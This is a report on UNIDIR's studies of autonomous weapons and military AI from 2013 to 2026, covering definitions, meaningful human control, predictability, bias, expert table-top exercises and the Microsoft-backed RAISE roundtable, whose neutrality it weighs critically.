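# UNIDIR's research and convening on artificial intelligence, security and autonomous weapons

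## The institute and its first studies of autonomous weapons, 2013–2018

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in Geneva, studies weapons, disarmament and international security. It has operated since 1980 and is autonomous within the UN, so its publications express its own views and bind nobody else. Governments and foundations fund it through voluntary contributions. Its director reports to the General Assembly on its work and finances, for example in the report for 2016 (United Nations, 2017). UNIDIR cannot make rules, which states do through treaties, but it can offer states studies and a place to talk.

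UNIDIR's work on artificial intelligence belongs to its Security and Technology Programme, which the institute lists alongside programmes on weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and space security. That work began with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robots". UNIDIR launched its project on these weapons the same year.

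Heyns had reported to the UN's human rights bodies. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, thought the subject belonged in disarmament forums and pressed member states to move it there. States took it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty for banning or restricting particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The CCW itself is a short framework, with a separately negotiated protocol for each kind of weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, counted 125 parties to the CCW in March 2018, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

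The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations. It decides by consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a text. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the April 2018 session. The group's mandate was to explore and agree on possible recommendations, and to consider the characteristics and a working definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Many of the delegates were diplomats without technical training, and UNIDIR wrote for them. The United Nations (2018) credited UNIDIR with a primer and other briefing material for negotiators and researchers.

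### Why "increasingly autonomous technologies"

Between 2014 and 2018 UNIDIR published nine short papers on what it called "the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies". The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the first ones. Canada, Germany and Ireland contributed later, and Microsoft's support began only in the 2020s. UNIDIR usually met with about a dozen specialists and then wrote up the problem under its own name. The papers clarify concepts and draw on findings from other fields, but they are not experimental evidence, since the work involved no weapons tests.

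UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) came out of a three-day meeting that March, which Heyns attended. UNIDIR made the title awkward deliberately. Diplomats were already using the terms "drones", "killer robots", "lethal autonomous robotics" and "supervised autonomy", which could refer to an object, a property of it or a use. UNIDIR chose "technologies" as the broadest word available, covering robots, machines, weapons and whole weapon systems. From the second paper on, the word also covered the know-how for designing and operating them.

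The phrase "increasingly autonomous" reflects UNIDIR's view that autonomy is a characteristic of particular functions rather than a kind of object. A vehicle may navigate by itself while a human picks its targets, so calling the whole vehicle autonomous is not very informative unless the function is specified. It also matters who sets the system's goals, how often it communicates, how good its sensors are, and where it operates. UNIDIR's example was the close-in gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The US Navy had used one, the Phalanx, since 1980, with almost no human control in real time and very little controversy. It fires at objects, in defence, in fairly empty surroundings. Comparable autonomy is likely to be judged differently in a city full of civilians.

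UNIDIR concluded that states should first identify the functions that worried them and leave definitions until later. This was sensible advice for 2014, but it only postponed the difficulty. Governments could use a list of variables to decide what to examine, but they would still have to decide where to set limits.

### Meaningful human control

The British NGO Article 36 had meanwhile coined the phrase "meaningful human control", which many states welcomed at the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. UNIDIR examined the phrase in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the second paper of the series, after another expert meeting that included Richard Moyes of Article 36.

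The NGO's own version was fairly precise in calling for meaningful human control over each individual attack. As the phrase spread, it no longer specified what humans should control. Some people applied it to weapon systems in general, others to the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The remaining words were just as vague. "Control" might require an operator who watches the system and makes every decision to attack, or, some would argue, it might be enough to design a weapon that behaves reliably and then let it run.

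Still, UNIDIR saw advantages in focusing on human control. Delegates can discuss it without understanding machine learning, and the discussion doesn't go out of date with each new product. It fits international humanitarian law (the law of war), which holds people responsible for decisions to attack. It also leaves room for ethical objections that tend to get little attention in a purely technical or legal debate. UNIDIR didn't think the idea was too vague to use, since the law of war already contains terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines.

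The harder problems arise in turning the phrase into a rule. It is unclear how anyone could control a weapon whose radio link the enemy has jammed, or what would happen when two equally advanced opponents fight at a speed no operator can follow. A strict standard could also rule out weapons that nobody had complained about. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had pointed out that many existing systems would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in May 2014.

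UNIDIR also examined the practical limits a rule might impose and found gaps in most of them. Limits on how long a weapon may run unsupervised have precedents, including the 1907 Hague rules on drifting sea mines. But a commander could reset the time limit, and outsiders would struggle to verify that a submarine drone out of radio contact had switched itself off. Limits on where a weapon may be used or what type of target it may attack are also hard to rely on, because armies have long used weapons in ways their designers never planned.

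The study concluded that meaningful human control "provides an approach to discussing" these weapons but is "not a solution" to the technical, legal and moral questions. CNAS's *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014) called the study an important contribution. The study's conclusion still held in October 2017. By then, as UNIDIR later recorded, 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban and many more endorsed meaningful human control, but there was no common definition of either the weapon or the control.

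### How safeguards can cause accidents

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) examined the danger that a weapon might kill people nobody meant to harm. Much of the CCW debate concerned a different issue, who would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

The argument draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied disasters in high-risk industries. He described complex systems, whose parts affect one another in ways the designers did not anticipate, and tightly coupled systems, which have no slack, so a fault in one part immediately spreads to the next. Together, these two properties produce hidden interactions, in which small failures combine out of the operators' sight or faster than the operators can respond. During the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, staff disbelieved some of their instruments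 because the readings did not fit their understanding of how the plant could behave. UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to have both properties, and expected those that rely on machine learning to add a third difficulty, since even the people who run a trained neural network do not fully understand the logic it has learned.

Adding safeguards to a complicated machine can also create risks, because every backup is one more component that can fail or interact with the others, and it makes the whole system harder to understand. Operators who trust a backup tend to take more risks, and those who work with automated advice tend to stop looking for evidence against it, a habit that researchers have documented in aviation and medicine. For these reasons, UNIDIR doubted the popular remedy of a human-machine team, in which the human catches the machine's mistakes. The human has to step in at the worst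 moment, with a poor idea of what the machine is doing, and may end up as a "designated scapegoat".

UNIDIR's argument rests entirely on analogies. Chernobyl, the lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig show that careful organisations can fail catastrophically, but not how often they do. UNIDIR also described the rival school, high reliability theory, which draws on cases such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents are rarer than one would expect. It replied that safety is never the only aim. For example, a commander may prefer radio silence to being able to shut a weapon down, and will not want the weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can counter it. This reply seems right for war in particular. It gives more support to the modest conclusion that a human in the loop does not by itself make a weapon safe than to the claim that accidents are inevitable.

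### Three ways to define the weapon

The GGE's mandate brought back the question of how to define autonomous weapons, which UNIDIR had advised states to postpone. In the sixth paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), UNIDIR sorted the competing definitions into three approaches.

A technology-centred definition describes a physical object by its technical features, as the CCW has usually done. It becomes outdated quickly, and the same hardware can be used for attack or defence, depending on the conditions under which its users let it fire. A human-centred definition starts from the role that a person keeps. It is accessible to governments without much technical expertise, but testing is difficult when the human counts as part of the system. A task-based definition names the functions delegated to the machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)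 uses this approach, defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The drawback for some states is that this definition covers weapons they already own.

A loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars, such as Israel's Harpy, shows how far the answers diverge, though the example is not UNIDIR's own. Its crew loads a library of radar signals, marks out an area and launches it. The weapon circles until its sensor detects a matching signal, then dives on the source without a human approving that particular target.

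- By technology: France's definition of 2016 is probably the nearest to this approach among those UNIDIR examined. It covers only systems with no link whatever to the chain of command, which would adapt to their surroundings and most likely learn by themselves. The munition compares signals with a list that people wrote. It is automatic, and so falls outside.
- By the human's role: the Dutch definition covers a weapon that engages targets matching preset criteria after a human decision to deploy it, where nobody can stop the attack once launched. Everything now depends on the radio link. Without one, the munition is autonomous. Fit a link that lets the crew call off the attack, and the same airframe with the same sensor is not.
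- By task: under the ICRC's definition the munition is autonomous with or without the link, because it can find, choose and strike a radar unaided.

Even the last answer is open to doubt because, as UNIDIR noticed, "select" has two possible meanings. It could refer to people choosing targets when they fill the target library, in which case hardly any weapon selects its own targets. It could also mean picking one radar out of several at the moment of attack, which would make the category very wide. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive similarly does not specify whether the commander or the weapon selects the target when a commander sends the weapon to hunt for several types of target.

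The governments in this example agree on how the munition works but have different concerns and, probably, different arsenals. UNIDIR warned that both supporters and opponents of the weapons would look for definitions that served their interests. It also criticised the definition used by the Netherlands, one of its funders, as "very narrow".

It proposed using all three approaches in order. States would first agree on the role that humans must keep, then on the tasks that put this role at risk, and then on technical features. They would also describe the whole category before deciding which part of it to regulate, so that a broad definition would not look like a broad ban. Separating description from regulation removes a real obstacle, but starting with the human role mostly moves the dispute, because states could not agree on what that role should be. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer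 Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), when the GGE settled its areas of work for 2018, it listed the characteristics of the weapons first and human-machine interaction second. That is close to the reverse of UNIDIR's order, although the list did not necessarily set the order of discussion.

### Intelligence, autonomy and bias

UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer on artificial intelligence, distinguished intelligence from autonomy. Delegates had often assumed that a more intelligent weapon must be more autonomous. Intelligence is a system's ability to work out the best course of action towards its goals, and autonomy is the freedom it has in pursuing them. A chess grandmaster with tied hands knows the winning move but cannot make it, while the radar-hunting munition has wide freedom to attack but very little intelligence. Machines do not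 become autonomous simply by becoming more capable; people grant them freedom as they come to trust them. This matters to regulators because it means that granting autonomy is a human decision, which can be refused.

The rest of the primer is dated. UNIDIR described all existing AI as confined to a single task or field, which was fair in 2018 but no longer is. Suchman (2018) immediately objected to the primer in *Unpriming the pump*. She noted that it named no authors but singled out Scharre for thanks, and inferred that the views of CNAS, a Washington think tank, were well represented in it. The inference is hard to check because the primer is unsigned, which is a problem for a briefing meant for negotiators.

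UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), the ninth paper, uses "bias" neutrally to mean any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, legal or moral, and an algorithm can meet one while violating another. For example, a lending program may predict defaults accurately by using race, or addresses as a proxy for it.

UNIDIR distinguished five sources of bias, three of them technical. First, training data may not match the place where the system is used. For a weapon, even a different soil composition could degrade sensor performance. Second, an algorithm may rely on information that it should not use. Third, the processing itself may skew the result, for example when a system has too few samples and relies on an assumption about how common each kind of object is. Engineers sometimes add a processing bias on purpose to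 offset a flaw in the data.

The other two sources of bias come from the users. Transfer bias appears when a force uses a weapon trained for open country in a crowded city. Interpretation bias appears when people misread the output. Suppose a weapon fires on any ship that crosses a line, but the commander believes it can tell friendly ships from hostile ones. The weapon will work as designed, but it will sink a friendly ship that crosses the line and spare a hostile one that stays just outside it.

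These military cases are hypothetical, and UNIDIR acknowledged that little had been written about bias in weapons. The evidence is firmer for civilian programs, where software meant to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend instead predicted whether the police would arrest them again, so past policing patterns influenced new decisions. UNIDIR thought that the only way to remove all bias was to replace the algorithm with a random number generator. It wanted developers and buyers to decide which biases mattered, and suggested that buyers demand details of the training data and the intended conditions of use. It cautioned that states do not necessarily collect this information in their legal reviews of new weapons.

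## Human control, predictability and the law of war, 2020–2026

By 2020 most states in the GGE agreed that a human should do more than stand ready to abort an attack at the last moment, but they had not agreed on what else the human should do. Over the next six years, UNIDIR studied the practical questions of what people need to know about a weapon to control it, who makes the decisions that lead to an attack, and which of those decisions a machine might take over.

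### Predictability and understandability

Delegates widely agreed that autonomous weapons must be "predictable" and "understandable", but the two words had no settled meaning. Arthur Holland Michel, an associate researcher at UNIDIR, tried to define them in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said it was also unclear how to measure or enforce a threshold for either quality.

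A system is predictable if it does what people expect and understandable if people can grasp why it behaves as it does. It may have one quality without the other. An image classifier might recognise tanks reliably on a test range although nobody can explain how. A weapon with one simple rule might surprise its users where many things fit the rule.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explained that predictability and understandability depend on the surroundings and the people using the system, as well as on the machine. The radar-hunting munition, again not UNIDIR's example, illustrates this. Over a desert with a single air-defence battery, the crew can say in advance what the munition will hit. If the enemy moves its radars into a town, the crew still knows the munition's targeting rule but can no longer foresee the result, even though the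 weapon is unchanged. Similarly, an engineer can interpret an odd reading that means nothing to an operator with a few weeks' training, but even the engineer may fail with only seconds to decide.

If a weapon's predictability depends on the setting, regulators cannot certify it once and for all, as they might certify the weapon's range. At most they can certify that people with a given training can anticipate the weapon's behaviour in given conditions, and UNIDIR listed the metrics for doing so among the unsolved technical problems. Spazian and colleagues went further and called autonomous weapons inherently unpredictable. That claim is hard to reconcile with the study's own argument that predictability depends on the setting, which implies that some of these weapons will be quite predictable in some settings.

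### Control along a chain of decisions

Someone therefore has to judge the setting, and much of that work happens long before an attack. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (2020), a UNIDIR infographic by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli, divides military decisions into strategic, operational and tactical levels.

UNIDIR called its framework for human control "the iceberg" because public debate concentrates on the visible tip, the stage at which an operator carries out the mission. Before that, political leaders decide whether to use force and within what limits. Developers have already fixed what the weapon can sense and do. Commanders and their advisers write the rules of engagement, choose and vet the targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians. A force that plans a strike in advance can exercise much of its control during planning, but a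 target that appears unexpectedly leaves more decisions to the people conducting the attack.

The framework usefully corrects the idea that control lies only in the final decision to fire. But if everyone along the chain holds a share of the control, a government can describe almost any weapon as controlled, since somebody must have approved the mission. The iceberg also shows how armed forces work when they follow the rules. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) made that condition explicit in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, writing that the use of force is never random or arbitrary if it complies strictly with the law.

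### Failures that are certain but unforeseeable

Even with careful planning, the weapon acts on data that it collects itself. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), Holland Michel examined how those data can cause problems. They may be incomplete, so that a weapon meant to destroy only equipment does not detect the people in a building. They may also be of low quality, for instance because of a dirty lens, or false because an enemy has planted them. Even accurate data may differ from those used to develop the system, as when a camera system trained in desert glare is used around headlights on a foggy morning.

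Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* (2021) included real cases in its account of the study. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. In a civilian experiment, researchers made a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35-mph speed-limit sign. These cases show that such errors happen, but not how often a fielded weapon would make them.

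Holland Michel found a paradox here for accountability. Suppose an army tests a weapon thoroughly, and no test suggests that its infrared sensor might mistake a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. In battle the sensor makes that mistake, and the weapon fires on a block of flats. The commander had no specific reason to expect the fault, so the law did not require any precaution against it, and a court could hardly blame the commander for taking none. Yet the commander did know that all autonomous systems fail at some point. If that general knowledge is enough for blame, anyone who uses such a weapon is responsible for whatever it does, however careful they were. If it is not enough, nobody is responsible for the most surprising failures.

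In UNIDIR's announcement of the study, Holland Michel said that autonomous systems are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong, since a 2016 UNIDIR paper had found unforeseeable failures in nuclear plants and spacecraft. Autonomous systems still differ from simpler weapons in how well their failures can be predicted. Some artillery shells always go astray, but an army that has fired thousands of them knows roughly what proportion will, and a commander can use that figure to judge the risk to civilians nearby. Tests cannot provide such a figure for a system whose failures depend on conditions the testers never reproduced.

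One possible solution is to base the duty on the general risk. A commander who cannot foresee how a weapon will fail can often foresee who will be near it when it does, and can keep it away from towns. Blame would then depend on the decision about where to use the weapon, whether or not anyone could have predicted the fault. Restricting autonomous weapons to unoccupied targets, such as other drones, is a version of this idea. Holland Michel objected that this restriction depends on the weapon's data, because a system that misreads a building may still hit people.

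UNIDIR held that states' legal reviews of new weapons had to provide part of the answer. According to Spazian and colleagues, a reviewer would have to anticipate how the weapon performs in its intended environment, model its possible failures and their effects, compare the training and testing conditions with those of actual use, and judge whether the people in charge could respond in time. If the system keeps learning, the reviewer would have to repeat the work. Existing test methods are inadequate for this, and UNIDIR called for a significant overhaul.

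### The table-top exercises

Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR ran six regional exercises on human control with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries. Governments nominated some of the experts, and UNIDIR invited the others independently. The published list of countries contains only 71 names. It includes the United States and Russia but not China, Israel or Türkiye.

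After a pilot run, Persi Paoli and colleagues limited the exercises to the tip of the iceberg, the execution of a mission, and divided it into five steps. For each step the experts chose among four arrangements:

- direct control, in which the system has no autonomy
- a human "in the loop", who must validate specific actions
- a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in
- a human "off the loop", who does neither

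They did this first in the abstract and then for four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. The scenarios varied in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether people were in it, whether its location was known, and how much the attack endangered civilians and civilian buildings. Technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful, and legal experts what was lawful.

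| Step | What happens | Where the experts leaned |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The weapon moves through the area in search of the target | Fairly open to autonomy; legal experts wanted a human in the loop where civilians were at higher risk |
| Fix and track | Sensors identify the target, follow it and monitor the surroundings | The same as for finding |
| Target | Final checks of the risk, the rules of engagement and the law | At higher risk to civilians, legal experts leaned towards direct control, while the others would also accept a human in the loop; at lower risk, all would accept looser control |
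| Engage | The weapon attacks, or the attack is off | The strictest control in most scenarios; an almost even split across all four options where the location was known and the risk to civilians low or absent |
| Assess | An evaluation of the effect and a decision on whether to attack again | The widest spread of views, with military experts the least cautious |

The experts reached no consensus on any scenario, and in none did they clearly want to permit or forbid autonomy at every step. The right level of control depended on the system's technical characteristics, the doctrine and restrictions its users had developed, the circumstances of the operation (including the target and the enemy), the system's military advantage over other available weapons, and the applicable law. Autonomy that seemed acceptable at one step might become unacceptable if the machine had already handled the previous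 step.

The radio link was a particular difficulty. Several legal experts would accept a human who only holds a veto, but a veto doesn't work if the signal doesn't get through. Fighting without a link would therefore remove a form of control that might have made autonomy acceptable, yet some military experts saw the ability to do so as a main advantage of autonomy. Others replied that without a link a commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing.

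Few participants chose either extreme across the steps, and most chose some form of human involvement. This is weak evidence of what their governments would accept. UNIDIR collected the scores to start discussions and said they were not meant to be statistically significant. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The almost even split on engagement in the low-risk case suggests that a fair number of experts would let a machine fire unsupervised if no civilians were near.

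Persi Paoli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that systems which perform every step outside any human control or supervision "are not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible". In the same year, Spazian and colleagues qualified this conclusion with "in all likelihood", which fits the evidence better. Both reports allowed that autonomy in selected tasks might be feasible and lawful under suitable conditions and with a legal framework that covers the weapon's whole life. Persi Paoli and colleagues added that it might also be militarily desirable.

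It is less clear which weapons the conclusion excludes. A radar-hunting munition without a radio link finds, tracks and strikes its target on its own, but its crew makes the legal checks before launch. If those earlier decisions count as control, as the iceberg implies, the munition is acceptable in principle, and so are many more capable weapons. The conclusion would then rule out only a system that no human has constrained at any stage, which hardly any government says it wants.

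The conclusion also dates from 2021, and its technical part has aged the most. The experts were considering AI confined to single tasks, as the 2018 primer had, and UNIDIR told them to assume only incremental progress over the next five to ten years. That assumption no longer holds because of general-purpose models. The exercises left out AI for planning, but by 2024 UNIDIR was describing emerging uses of large language models in military decision support, intelligence and wargaming. The comparison with cars is also out of date. Persi Paoli and colleagues noted that the public could not yet use fully autonomous cars, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

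The contrast they drew between roads and battlefields still holds. Road authorities can adapt a street to help a driverless car, while an enemy will jam, deceive and hide from a weapon. Better models may cope with more of this, but civilian success does not prove that they do. The software's capability does not settle the military part of the judgement, which depended on whether commanders would trust a weapon they cannot constrain, or the legal part, which depended on how states interpret the law.

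### What the operator can see

A human on the loop can supervise only what the controls and screens show. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) examines what this supervision requires, drawing on interviews with eight specialists and research into automated vehicles. The interface must let operators achieve their goals easily, and operators must be properly trained to use it. Machine learning makes both harder. Users may trust the system too much or too little, and if it keeps learning, their understanding of how it works becomes outdated and they need retraining.

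Puscas thought it worthwhile for designers to add displays that reveal part of the system's reasoning, but warned that these give operators one more thing to interpret, which can weaken control. Most of her evidence, as she acknowledged, comes from older, more predictable automation, so it probably understates the difficulty. It does show that putting a person "on the loop" does not guarantee that they can do the job.

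### Which rule requires what

The earlier studies all assumed that the use of autonomous weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, and states in the GGE said the same. UNIDIR's next project, which began in 2024, examined what they meant by compliance. In March 2025 UNIDIR published a background paper comparing public statements by states, scholars and other experts on how the law applies to these weapons.

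All the states started from the position that the law of war applies, but their statements differed so much in form and content that they were difficult to compare coherently. Some of the relevant rules had received little attention. When states described measures that they take, could take or should take to protect civilians, they often did not specify whether those measures came from a rule of the law of war.

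Whether a limit is a legal requirement or a policy choice determines who has to comply with it. Suppose a state favours a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets. If the limit follows from the existing duty to take precautions in an attack, other states bound by that duty must also observe it in comparable circumstances. If it is only sensible policy, a state can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Two delegations may support the same limit for these different reasons and discover that they disagree only when they have to put the limit in writing.

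Between November 2024 and March 2025, UNIDIR also sought governments' views directly, through bilateral talks and through consultations held with regional partners in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore. Most participants were government-affiliated experts in law, policy and defence, and a few were scholars. Yasmin Afina described the results in *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Officials can speak more freely under this rule, but readers cannot take a view recorded in Pretoria, for example, as the position of any particular government or of the whole region.

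The project led to a set of worked cases, the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). It sets out realistic situations on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions about compliance with the law. It also covers conflicts within states as well as between them, so it goes well beyond the four land scenarios of 2021. UNIDIR suggested that governments use the cases domestically to test their policies and rules of engagement, and internationally to compare their readings of the law. States with little capacity to model such situations could use the cases as they are. The compendium is well suited to addressing the gap that the background paper found, because a delegation answering a specific question about a specific attack will find it harder to leave out the rule it relies on.

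### From discussion to drafting

These studies have not been shown to have directly influenced the wording of GGE texts. Spazian and colleagues arranged UNIDIR's findings under the GGE's topics in 2021, but the GGE documents they cite show only what states were discussing, not whether states had taken up any of the findings. One GGE text closely parallels a proposal from outside UNIDIR. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC proposed controlling autonomous weapons through limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision during use. Puscas pointed out that the GGE chair's summary for that year contains the same three elements.

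States in the GGE had agreed on 11 guiding principles by 2019, but SIPRI (2025) judged that more than a decade of talks had brought limited progress and that states remained divided. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, described an online meeting on 28 January 2026 at which the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented changes to a draft "rolling text" of elements for a possible instrument.

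The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. If they prevail, states would still have to observe the measures that the drafters tie to existing law, but could ignore the rest.

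## The roundtable and the global conferences, 2023–2026

The GGE deals only with autonomous weapons. Armed forces also use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, move supplies and train soldiers, but states at the UN hardly discussed these uses in the early 2020s. Grand-Clément (2023) described them for diplomats in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*. She drew on published research, interviews and an expert workshop to identify 18 "upstream" tasks, which come before anyone selects or attacks a target. They fall into four areas: command and control, information management, logistics and training.

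For each task, she listed what AI could already do and what experts thought it would probably do by 2035. AI might combine data from many sources and make predictions from them, run simulations, or draw up alternative plans for a commander. The list covered what was technically feasible, not what armies had adopted.

These uses can affect who gets hit, even though none of them fires a weapon. If software wrongly combines two intelligence reports, a planner may put a farm building on the target list, and the officer who approves the strike may check every later step without noticing the error. Grand-Clément wanted states to discuss upstream tasks together with the use of weapons, partly because one affects the other. She also thought AI might enter upstream tasks more easily, since it is less visible there and decision makers may find it less controversial.

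Her forecast now looks too cautious. She expected mainly improvements to existing tools and no ground-breaking change in these tasks in the near future. The workshop took place in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although she held more interviews in 2023. In June 2026, a UNIDIR conference included three talks on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Some governments were also looking beyond weapons. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. SIPRI noted that the organisers postponed the third, which Spain held in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit has open sessions, some led by companies, academics and civil society groups, and a political track in which invited governments adopt a non-binding document.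 The Dutch foreign ministry also set up a global commission of 17 members, which published its guidance in September 2025. Because REAIM is outside the UN, a single delegation cannot block it, as one could block the GGE, but states that did not take part have little reason to accept the results.

### RAISE and its members

UNIDIR launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft in March 2024, at the Bellagio Center in Italy. RAISE is a standing group of specialists, separate from the REAIM summits of governments, but UNIDIR coordinated the two. It wrote the group's policy brief partly to prepare for the REAIM summit in Seoul, convened the group's second meeting there a few days before the summit, and held a joint session with Microsoft at the summit.

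UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members of the roundtable, and some others have chosen not to be named. Those listed include researchers from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Tsinghua University and the Diplomatic Academy of Russia. Others work for the Dutch foreign ministry, the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore, think tanks in India and Pakistan, the ICRC, and companies such as Hitachi and Advai, a British firm that tests AI systems. Two work for Microsoft and two for UNIDIR. UNIDIR says that taking part does not imply a specific position on security and defence, so the participation of Chinese and Russian members does not show that Beijing or Moscow endorses the group's proposals.

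### The six priorities

The participants at Bellagio chose six priorities, and *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) sets out recommendations for them.

The first was a shared knowledge base. Afina and Persi Paoli thought that universal definitions were unattainable and that endless disagreement over them could delay progress, as it had in the GGE's early years. They proposed that UNIDIR keep a "living" lexicon of how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control", and a similar catalogue of risks. Both would help show where agreement was possible. The proposal built on UNIDIR's 2014 advice to leave definitions until later.

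Trust-building meant building trust among states, in the technology, and in the people who make and use it. The brief called on governments to state how they interpret the law, and on experts to translate legal requirements into technical ones. It also proposed international benchmarks and ways of monitoring compliance. Afina and Persi Paoli wanted "red lines" too, but only ones based on evidence rather than exaggerated fears. There is little evidence of harm from a weapon that nobody has used yet, so this condition could be hard to meet and, read strictly, would rule out most preventive bans.

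On the human element, they proposed a study of how people help or hinder a system at each stage of its life. They also proposed that buyers budget for training and oversight, and that a global network of scientists develop affordable tools for keeping AI secure and controllable.

The section on data practices dealt largely with bias. For example, carrying a gun means different things in different cultures, which matters if a system helps to identify fighters. The brief recommended verifiable data standards, and legal reviews and human rights assessments that states would repeat as systems change.

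Life-cycle management meant procurement guidelines and rules for retiring a system. An army might sell old software to a buyer who knows nothing of its past use and so cannot predict how it will behave.

Destabilization included arms races, disinformation and the spread of military AI to malicious groups. For these risks, the brief recommended norms for states and companies, either voluntary or set by treaty. It also recommended controls on technology transfer that would still give countries equitable access to AI.

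Much of the brief proposes further studies, networks and platforms, some of which RAISE itself could run. It does not rank the priorities. The procurement guidelines and retirement rules are among the most practical ideas because a government can adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

### Is RAISE neutral?

UNIDIR calls RAISE "neutral, trusted and independent". The claim could mean that RAISE favours no government, or that it favours neither the companies that sell AI nor the people who want to restrict it.

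The membership supports the claim about governments, since few groups on military AI include Chinese, Russian and Western specialists. The funders are a less varied group. In 2024 the Security and Technology Programme was funded by Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Microsoft. A year later, the United Kingdom was not on the list (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). By June 2026 France had joined, and Czechia and Norway were no longer listed (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026, *Benchmark I*). All these governments except Switzerland's are military allies of the United States. South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit, also supported RAISE directly.

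The evidence on industry is less reassuring. Microsoft, which sells cloud services to armed forces, helped to launch RAISE and helps to fund the programme. Michael Karimian, one of Microsoft's two listed members, spoke at UNIDIR's 2025 conference and was one of the five jurors who reviewed proposals for it. UNIDIR stated that the jurors acted in an independent capacity. Advai helped to fund the same conference, and its chief executive and head of defence both spoke there. Nobody from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or Article 36 is on the members' list, although either could have someone among the unlisted members.

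UNIDIR wants companies to take part. One reason, according to the policy brief, is that much of the research and investment is in the private sector. UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) quoted Gosia Loj, co-deputy head of the programme, who called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset in designing rules for AI. UNIDIR's publications carry a notice that their views are not necessarily those of its sponsors.

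These are good reasons to consult companies, but not to have one help pay for the discussion. Microsoft has a commercial interest in any rules that result, even if its staff are sincere. This does not show that Microsoft changed a recommendation, and the brief included measures that a seller of AI might dislike, such as human rights assessments and a possible treaty. RAISE seems reasonably neutral between governments, but believing that it is neutral between industry and those who want to restrict industry requires more trust in UNIDIR's judgement.

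### The conference of March 2025

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics on 27–28 March 2025, at the Palais des Nations in Geneva and online. UNIDIR reported nearly 500 participants and more than 50 expert speakers. The participant figure is probably approximate, because UNIDIR had already used it when it announced the event.

The programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025) followed the six priorities. The first day covered destabilization, life-cycle management and data, with talks on drones in cities, the forensic investigation of AI systems and safety testing at Google. The second day had a panel of technology leaders, followed by sessions on the human element, regional perspectives and capacity-building. In the final session, ambassadors from China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea discussed trust.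 The programme listed no US government official, and Russia's only speaker, Vadim Kozyulin, came from the Diplomatic Academy.

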